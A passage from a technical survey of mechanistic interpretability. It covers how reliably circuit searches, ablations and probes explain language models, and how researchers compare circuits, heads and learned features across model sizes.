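Later work has covered more models and tasks, though not always larger models. In 2026, Bair and colleagues searched six models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the same procedure worked on all of them for mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits in Llama 3.1 in finer detail, through the individual neurons inside each MLP layer, whereas Lieberum and colleagues had treated each of Chinchilla's MLP layers as a single component.

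## Checking whether the circuit found is an artefact of the method

Two searches for the same circuit can return different sets of connections that work equally well. Anyone comparing circuits across prompt types or model sizes therefore has to find out how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the search. Each of the usual tests can also mislead in a different way.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

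Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this problem in the five Pythia models described earlier. Each prompt is a random list of words in which the same five words appear twice in the same order. The first time, they are followed by a sixth word and then ten unrelated words. The second time, the model has to supply the sixth word. Induction heads can do this for any word, so the task stays the same whichever words the prompt contains.

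The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in Pythia's training text and matched them for length across the bands. For a fifth set, they mixed the bands and chose common words more often. They drew new words three times for each set in each of five models and ran the ACDC search on each draw, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits did well on the usual tests. In the four models above 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits left the model with at most one correct answer in 225. Each circuit also outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

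The circuits also seemed specialised. A common measure of overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4b, this measure averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same set of words and 0.366 for circuits from different sets. The gap was small in every model but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. From these results alone, a researcher could have reported that the models process rare and common words differently.

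#### Running each circuit on the other words

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested every circuit on all five sets of words. The last column of the table shows how much of a full circuit's accuracy remains when the model keeps only the connections found for all five sets.

| Model | Accuracy on the circuit's own words (%) | Accuracy on the other words (%) | Accuracy kept by connections found for all five sets (%) |
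|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42 | 39 | 71 |
| Pythia-160m | 92 | 90 | 67 |
| Pythia-410m | 96 | 95 | 53 |
| Pythia-1b | 93 | 90 | 45 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88 | 86 | 14 |

On average, a circuit lost at most about three percentage points on words from other sets, but these averages obscure one larger gap in Pythia-1.4b. In that model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. The researchers think the search pruned the common-word circuits further and removed connections still needed for rarer words. Results from a second task, subject-verb agreement, support this explanation. In that task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently bigger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

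The connections common to all five sets were not enough to do the task well in the larger models. Adding those found for three or four sets closed at least 99% of the performance gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters, so the connections found for only one set were hardly needed. About nine in ten of those single-set connections appeared in only one of the three draws, so they were probably noise from the search.

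Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that connections specific to one set helped on the other sets 81 to 97% as much as on their own set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The added connections therefore probably included many that several sets share, and those should transfer.

#### Repeating the search and tightening the test

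Circuits found using different draws from the same set of words differed almost as much as circuits found using different sets. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in the circuits from all three draws, yet each circuit did about as well on another draw's words as on its own, so a single search can't show which connections the model needs.

The evaluation method can hide the fact that a circuit lacks connections it needs. When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search rejected. For the strict core of Pythia-1.4b, this looser test raised accuracy from about 12% to 97%. The looser test is reasonable for a claim about which components matter, but it can't support a claim about how they are connected.

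The search method also affects the result. Circuits found by EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, scored only 2 to 15% in the four larger models when they had as many connections as ACDC's circuits. They needed two to five times as many to reach half of the full model's accuracy. Researchers who use EAP-IG on many model sizes should therefore check that its circuits can do the task before comparing them. The EAP-IG circuits also showed little specialisation, with an advantage of at most 4.6 points on their own words.

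#### Swapping internal values

An *interchange intervention* tests whether two conditions represent something in the same way. The researchers took the residual-stream vector at the end of one prompt, put it into the model's run on another prompt, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts used words of similar frequency.

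The swap worked best in late layers, and in three of the models it worked best close to the last layer. By then the vector may already contain the finished answer. The result therefore shows that the models represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence of how they compute that answer. The one real difference in processing was that the models settled on their answer later for rare words, 78 to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72% for common words.

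#### A task with two known mechanisms

Finding no difference means little unless the same tests can detect one when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determined which of two rules applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to answer from a table it had memorised in training.

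Seven of the transformers learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads above the first layer impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, while disabling the MLPs in the same layers had the opposite effect. The researchers therefore established that the two rules depended on different components before searching for any circuits.

They then applied the same search and transfer tests to these six. Circuits from repeated searches for one rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy fell to 58% on the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are as different as copying and recall.

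#### Limits of the study

The main results come from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters in a single family, and from variation in word frequency alone. The researchers repeated only some of the analyses on subject-verb agreement. The smallest advantage the transfer test could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at every position in the prompt at once, so the test could miss differences in the positions at which the model uses that connection. The researchers did not look for specialised features inside a component. The 75 searches took about 736 hours of GPU time, which limited the number of repeats.

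### What this means for comparing model sizes

A small model and a large model may compute the same thing when the circuits extracted from them look different. Even two circuits extracted from the same model, Pythia-1.4b, on the same kind of words have an overlap below 0.4.

The search can even create a false scaling trend. In the earlier table of Pythia circuits, the share of connections common to all five sets of words generally fell with model size, but the loss on other words stayed between one and three points. The share may have fallen because larger models have more redundant routes that the search could find, rather than because their circuits are more specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but not established by them.

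Circuits that look similar can also work differently. In work by Franco and colleagues, the same heads in the indirect object circuit carried different signals for different sentence templates.

### Several valid explanations of one network

The problem remains even when the search is exhaustive. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

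One study checked every possible circuit in a network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. The study also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that, when altered, behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

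In later experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might limit the interpretations in the same way. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it rules out fewer explanations than a language task would. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits.

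### Components that compensate for a loss

Removing a component can also understate what it normally does, as with GPT-2's name movers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled one layer's attention at a time.

When researchers disabled a layer of the model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

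Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single heads in models of several families and sizes. They compared a head's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the drop in that logit when they removed the head. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

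Some of the repair seen after a head is removed is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the residual-stream vector, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so a search will still find most of the important ones. Self-repair is more of a problem when comparing model sizes. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 in both a small and a large model, but self-repair offsets more of the ablation's effect in the large model, ablation will make the head look less important there. Measuring the direct effect as well will reveal this.

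### The choice of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units
- whether to alter components, connections or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the correct signal or restore it
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

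Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices about how to ablate the model when testing a circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the indirect object circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues also found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices. The value that replaces an ablated activation affects what the circuit has to do. If it is an average that preserves the grammar, for example, the circuit doesn't have to supply the grammar.

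Bayat Makou and colleagues' results also depended on the values used for ablation. With values from corrupted prompts, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own words in every model. The advantage disappeared with zeros and was not significant with averages, so they attribute it to the corrupted values. But zeros reduced the three largest models to near chance, which would have made an advantage hard to detect. With averages, the connections outside the core of Pythia-1.4b raised accuracy by 14 points on their own words and 9 on the others, so this comparison does not rule out a small real advantage.

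#### Circuits that every task needs

A whole circuit, like a single head, can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of similar components. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers.

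The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and a second search method found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. In this study, the choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task than circuits made of whole components. The effect of removing a task's own circuit differed by 29 points from the effect of removing another task's. But most of the neurons in a circuit changed from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half the prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, while whole components that recurred that often made up 89%.

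### Probes that read unused information

A *probe*, like the readout in Farrugia-Roberts's experiment, is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a variable from a model's internal values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and have no further effect on the answer.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether a model uses the information that probes can decode from it, on a task whose requirements they knew. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions that the depth probe used had almost no effect on accuracy, even in harder versions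 of the task. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random position.

In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the directions their probes found for depth and distance between brackets helped to determine which tokens the attention head attended to. The models' answers may therefore depend on this information through a route that the first ablation didn't block.

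Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Changing certain middle-layer values altered the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those values. In the last layer, probes could read the count from values that no longer affected the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a probe for true and false statements into learned features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour, so examining the probe more closely was not enough to identify those that did. The researchers had to ablate features to find them.

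*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that a model represents a property. The first, which is the only one a probe tests, is that the model's internal values contain information about the property. The second is that removing this information harms performance. The third is that inserting the relevant values can make the model treat an input without the property as if it had it.

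### What researchers can claim without a unique circuit

Circuit research can still be useful despite these problems. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not identify a unique circuit, but repeated searches, transfer tests and interchange interventions gave them good evidence that rare and common words go through largely the same computation. Méloux and colleagues write that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a model will do and lets researchers control it.

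This defence supports claims that two conditions share a computation, but not claims about what that computation is. Circuits that calculate XOR in either way would give the same answers and pass the same transfer tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that matches a model's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps. To establish the steps, researchers have to find an intermediate value that differs between the candidate algorithms, alter it, and see which algorithm predicts the result. More than one algorithm may still pass this test, as the XOR network shows.

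### A checklist

1. Repeat the search on at least three fresh sets of prompts, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. Keep the connections that appear in most of the searches.
2. Test the circuit with only its listed connections intact. Treat the looser test as an upper bound.
3. Before claiming that two conditions use different mechanisms, run each condition's circuit on the other's prompts.
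4. Try the whole procedure on a small model that is known to use two mechanisms.
5. Compare the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random sets of similar components and circuits for unrelated tasks.
6. Use at least two kinds of ablation, check that each leaves enough accuracy to measure, and report direct effects too.
7. When a probe finds a variable, alter that variable inside the model and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

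## Comparing components across model sizes

Layer and head numbers do not identify matching attention heads in different models. A head in layer 9 of a larger model, for example, has no counterpart by number in Pythia-70m, which has only six layers. Head numbers are arbitrary even between models of the same shape. Swapping two heads' weights within a layer would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, because the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in two models, even if the models share an architecture and training data. *LEMON* (2026) describes a comparison of an attention pattern associated with made-up answers in two models that each have 32 layers of 32 heads. The pattern's strength in a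 head of one model had a correlation of only 0.04 with its strength in the same-numbered head of the other.

Researchers have to match components across model sizes by what they do, by their causal role in the model's answer, or by learned features that the models share.

### Matching heads by function and by causal role

To match heads by function, researchers give every head in every model the same test and keep those that pass. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token, as the earlier head in an induction circuit does. A head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the previous token, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence except the first.

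Trott tested Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds per size and 16 checkpoints. In all four sizes, the best head's score began to climb after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the best head's score. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed faster and reached higher scores. The heads' locations were much less consistent. Among the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest head was usually in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, so matching heads by layer would have failed even at a single size.

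A score like this measures where a head attends, but not whether the model uses the result. Heads that pass one test can also differ on another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that seem to help Pythia models disambiguate words. The heads in the 410-million-parameter model still did this when the words' position or part of speech changed, while those in the 14-million-parameter model were much less robust. The small model's heads may do something narrower that happens to help with the original sentences. A matching test should therefore vary the input in several ways.

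Matching by causal role requires patching. Two heads match if they receive information from the same kinds of earlier component and have the same effect on later ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found heads that have the same function but opposite effects on the answer, a difference that matching by function alone would miss. These *copy suppression heads* lower the probability of a word that has already appeared when the model is about to predict it again. In GPT-2 small, they are the negative heads in the indirect object task, which lower the probability of the correct answer, "Mary". In Pythia, they help with the task because they mostly lower the probability of "John", which appears twice.

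Researchers can also repeat the whole search in each model and check whether the heads it finds behave alike. *Weight Patching* (2026) did this for instruction-following Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. In each model, the heads that mattered most for following instructions gave far more attention per token to the instruction than randomly chosen heads did. The same heads did not do so in the versions without instruction training.

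### Circuits in Pythia from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

The most thorough comparison of circuits across sizes is Tigges and colleagues' study of the Pythia family. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. In the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, they measured only behaviour. The last column of the table gives the correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit.

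| Task | Example | Correct continuation | Correlation of circuit size with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | 0.6 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 0.9 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | 0.72 |

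For each model, task and checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues ranked the connections with EAP-IG and kept the smallest set that retained at least 80% of the full model's performance.

#### When the components appear

Tigges and colleagues then looked among the heads in the circuits for induction heads, name movers, copy suppression heads and *successor heads*, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Most models, whatever their size, formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and successor heads at about the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the indirect object task. They scaled each model's scores relative to its own history, so the curves show when a function appeared but not whether larger models had more of it.

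Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

#### Whether the algorithm stays the same

If heads exchange roles, the model's method might also have changed. Tigges and colleagues tested for this on the indirect object task, using path patching to measure three links in the circuit: from the name movers and copy suppression heads to the answer, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads. For each link, they divided the effect of the expected heads by the effect of all heads that could act at that point. For example,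 if the expected heads change the logit difference by 1.5 and all heads together change it by 2, the score is 75%.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the link to the answer scored above 70%, and the other links generally scored above 50%. None of the scores changed sharply when individual heads swapped roles. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160m did not use duplicate-token heads. Other differences are possible, since up to half of an effect could come from unclassified heads. The test for the earliest link was also loose, because a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to count. Even so, the results are good evidence that models across an almost 18-fold range of sizes use broadly the same algorithm.

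#### A shared mechanism without a trend

All the models except the smallest ended training at about the same level on these tasks, so the study doesn't explain a scaling trend. Tigges and colleagues had chosen simple tasks so that small models could do them. Larger models did not consistently learn faster either. On the indirect object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as Pythia-160m. The researchers suggest that the similar timing across model sizes fits the quantization model, in which networks learn the most frequently used skills first.

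The one clear effect of size was that Pythia-70m never learned the indirect object task, so Tigges and colleagues left it out of the test of the algorithm. A researcher who wanted to explain why performance improves with size would start with that model and look for what part of the mechanism is missing. For instance, it might have no name movers, or its name movers might receive no useful signal about where to attend.

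### Measuring whether a mechanism has grown

Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models need more components for the same task, and suggest that more heads take on the same role instead of each head becoming more specialised. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With six Pythia models in this range, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for the greater-than task does. Tigges and colleagues also averaged circuit size over all checkpoints, including early ones where, by their own account, a circuit means little because the model can't yet do the task.

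Bayat Makou and colleagues' Pythia circuits contained a falling share of the model's connections, from 31% at 70 million parameters to 3% at 1.4 billion. This is compatible with the growing count of components that Tigges and colleagues reported, because a circuit can gain many components and still become a smaller part of the model. Pythia-70m has 48 attention heads and Pythia-2.8b has 1,024, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

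The choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose a researcher looks for name movers in a small and a large model and finds the following.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 144 | 1,024 |
| Name movers | 3 | 10 |
| Name movers as a share of all heads | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Direct effect of the strongest name mover (logits) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Direct effect of all name movers together (logits) | 3.0 | 3.2 |

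The number of name movers has more than tripled, while their share of all heads and the effect of the strongest have both halved. Their combined effect on the answer has barely changed, so if the large model does the task much better, more copying by name movers is probably not the reason. The combined effect is the most useful of these measures for explaining a change in behaviour, because it is in the same units as the model's preference for the right answer.

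### Attention design as a rival to size

The Pythia models share one basic design, so a study of that family can't show how much a circuit depends on the design. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that design matters more than size. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a *query* for the current token with a *key* for each token up to that point, then mixes and copies the tokens' *value* vectors. Each Pythia head has its own keys and values, whereas Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values.

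Venkatesh tested three models from each family on the indirect object task, on repeated random tokens and on factual questions. The table gives the number of heads Venkatesh had to remove, in order of estimated importance, to reduce a model's performance by 80%. The last two columns are both for factual questions. The first of them uses the questions that each model answered correctly, and the second uses only those that all three models in its family answered correctly.

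| Model | Indirect object | Repeated tokens | Facts this model knew | Facts its whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 needed fewer removals on every task. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, which would make many large modern models easier to study than their size suggests.

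However, the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would take matched models trained with and without it. The factual prompts differed too, since Pythia had to complete a sentence and Qwen2.5 had to answer a question.

The removals may not be equivalent either. Venkatesh explains the concentration by noting that removing one set of keys and values disrupts every query head that shares it. Each removal therefore disrupts six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, half of those in a layer, but only one in Pythia. A fairer comparison would remove Pythia's heads in groups of six.

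#### Damage from the first layer

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both the indirect object task and factual recall was in the first layer. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so removing a head there may damage the model in general. Bair and colleagues found a similar early head in Llama 3.1 8B, whose removal lowered scores on almost everything. A first-layer head is also unlikely to do the whole indirect object task, because the task's steps run through several layers.

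As a control for the indirect object task, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that the models can lose some heads safely, but not that the critical head is specific to the task. A better control would remove other heads from the first layer and measure how much each removal raises the loss on ordinary text.

#### The smallest Qwen model

Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change, or "phase transition", in Qwen2.5's factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the evidence is inconsistent. The number of removals needed in the 0.5-billion-parameter model is eight in one passage, but one in the results table and another passage. If the correct number is one, it is the same in all three models. The location of the critical head does change, from layer 4 (counting from 0) in the smallest model to layer 0 in the other two.

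A further ablation in the first layer lowered factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by 97% and 93% in the larger ones. The paper describes this ablation in one place as removing a single set of keys and values, and in another as removing all of the layer's attention. Under either description, the result suggests that the two larger models depend more on their first layer. This is weak evidence of a threshold, because there is only one model at each of the three sizes.

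#### What the Pythia figures show

Some of the Pythia results raise questions about the tests. The models' average logit differences on the indirect object task were only 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in Wang and colleagues' study, so there was little performance to lose. On repeated tokens, Pythia-160M did worse than random guessing, and Venkatesh concludes that it has no working induction heads. But Tigges and colleagues found working induction heads in the same model's indirect object circuit.

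The 135 heads removed from Pythia-160M are 94% of its 144. For the facts that the whole family knew, the share removed falls to 13% at 1.4 billion parameters and 9% at 6.9 billion. Measured as a share of heads, factual recall becomes more concentrated as Pythia grows, which fits poorly with the idea that size matters little.

None of this contradicts Tigges and colleagues, who measured how many components are enough to do a task, whereas Venkatesh measured how many must be removed to stop the model doing it. A model with many backup heads could have a small circuit by the first measure and a large one by the second. Venkatesh's figures are a good reason not to pool model families when relating circuit size to model size. In a sample of small Pythia models and large Qwen2.5 models, circuits would seem to become more concentrated with scale even if attention design caused the whole difference.

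### Comparing learned features

Researchers can avoid the question of what counts as one head by comparing learned features instead. They usually obtain these from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a long list. Separate autoencoders produce separate lists, so researchers still have to match features across models.

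Researchers can compare models of different sizes without matching their individual features by calculating the same statistic inside each model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. For each model, the researchers divided the number of features active on both a paragraph and its translation by the number active on either.

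This difference in internal organisation between a larger and a smaller model suggests why a larger model might apply in one language what it learned in another. But the evidence comes from only two models, whose sizes Anthropic doesn't give and whose training data may have differed. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of English and other languages and found that the mixture shapes how they represent languages. Separating this effect from the effect of size would require models of several sizes trained on the same mixture.

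#### Translating between two models

*Model stitching* compares the models' internal vectors directly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a simple map from a vector $h_A$ in a small model to the corresponding vector in a larger one:

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b$$

where the matrix $P$ and the vector $b$ are learned. They trained a second map in the other direction. They could then run the early layers of one model, translate the result and finish in the other model's later layers. The table gives the loss in nats, with the models' own losses for comparison.

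| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models still predict text reasonably well, so the two sizes must represent much of the same information in similar ways. But none of them predicts it better than the smaller model alone. The one that starts in the smaller Gemma model and finishes in the larger has a loss 0.76 nats higher than the smaller model's.

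Chen and colleagues also moved learned features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that track meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. This would be a plausible mechanism for better factual knowledge, but the experiment only used features from the smaller model, so it couldn't show what the larger one had added.

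#### One list of features for both models

A *crosscoder* learns a single list of features for several models. As *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, each model or checkpoint has its own encoder, which calculates feature strengths from its vectors, and its own decoder, which turns those strengths back into vectors. If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the decoder vectors for feature $i$ in models A and B, the ratio

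$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

is near 1 if only A uses the feature, near 0 if only B does, and 0.5 if both use it equally.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, note that training a crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models lowers the error twice. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average ratio of only 0.89. To correct this bias, they reserved part of the feature list for each model. On artificial data with known answers, the modified crosscoder found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but usually also produced more false positives. In a comparison of model sizes, a standard crosscoder would therefore tend to hide features that the larger model had added,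 and the modified one might overstate how many there were.

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether a feature was exclusive to one of two models by translating it into the other with a separately trained linear map. They then strengthened the feature in both models and compared how their answers changed. The same check would suit a small and a large model from one family.

The newest of these methods still match what features represent better than how models use them. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one list of features on four models from different families, all with about a billion parameters. They could then connect a new model to the list without changing it, which would make it easier to add larger models, but they haven't tested this on much larger ones. For 88 of 90 sampled features, one description fitted the feature in all four models. But scores for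 how the features functioned in each model had an average correlation of only about 0.5 between models. Two models can therefore use a feature with the same meaning differently, so researchers who match features across sizes still have to alter each feature in both models and compare the effects.

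## Testing whether a component accounts for the trend

A component can grow with model size without contributing to the behaviour that improves alongside it. After matching a component across sizes, researchers therefore need further evidence that it accounts for the trend. The table lists four tests, starting with the easiest to pass.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result in the component's favour | What remains open |
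|---|---|---|---|
| Change together | Measures the component and the behaviour in every model | Both change over the same range of sizes | Something else may drive both |
| Removal | Ablates the component in every model | The gap between small and large models shrinks | Both models may need a component that works equally well in each |
| Supply | Gives the smaller model the larger one's version of the component | The smaller model's score rises | The larger model may reach its score in another way |
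| Prediction | Fixes a rule, then measures the component in new models | The rule predicts their behaviour better than size or loss does | The component may only accompany the cause |

Most things inside a model change with size, so many components will change along with a capability even if they don't contribute to it. Comparing models of equal size is a stricter test. Zhao and colleagues found that models of the same size could succeed or fail depending on the random seed, so a researcher can check whether the component is strong in the runs that succeed and weak in those that fail.

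The easier tests are still needed when a component passes a harder one. A component can predict a behaviour without contributing to it, much as a falling barometer predicts rain.

### Calculating the share of a rise

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 on some test and a large one scores 0.70. When a researcher ablates the component, the scores fall to 0.35 and 0.45. The component was worth 0.05 to the small model and 0.25 to the large one, so it accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30 rise. If $S$ is a model's normal score and $S'$ its score after ablation, then

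$$\text{share} = \frac{(S_{\text{large}} - S'_{\text{large}}) - (S_{\text{small}} - S'_{\text{small}})}{S_{\text{large}} - S_{\text{small}}} = \frac{0.25 - 0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.67$$

The other 0.10 is the gap that remains between the two ablated models, and something else must explain it.

The share is less precise than the scores. If each score comes from 1,000 questions and the four scores are independent, the share has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 52% and 82%. Differences between seeds add uncertainty.

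A large share also doesn't show that the component improved. Suppose guessing scores 0.25, and both models rely on a head that reads the letters of the answer options equally well in each. Removing the head reduces both models to guessing, which lowers the small model's score by 0.15 and the large model's by 0.45. The formula then attributes the entire rise to the head, although the head is no better in the large model. A fairer comparison would be to weaken the large model's component to its strength in the small model instead of removing it.

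#### When effects don't add

The calculation assumes that a component adds the same amount to the score whatever the rest of the model does. But in many tasks, one component's effect depends on another's, as when a task has two steps and the score is the product of their success rates.

| Model | Step A | Step B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Small, with the large model's A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
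| Small, with the large model's B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Large | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Replacing the small model's step A with the large model's raises the small model's score by 0.16. The reverse replacement lowers the large model's score by 0.20. Step A therefore accounts for either 53% or 67% of the rise in score between the two models, and step B for 33% or 47%. The difference of 0.04 comes from the two steps improving together, so it can't be attributed to either step alone. A study that can run both experiments should report both figures.

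Removing components one at a time can give a very wrong estimate of each one's share of the gain. If the large model gained two components that are both essential, removing either one could destroy the whole gain, and their shares would add up to 200%. If each can stand in for the other, or if self-repair makes up for the loss, removing either one may barely reduce the gain. Removing both at once reveals these cases, because the joint loss then differs from the sum of the separate losses.

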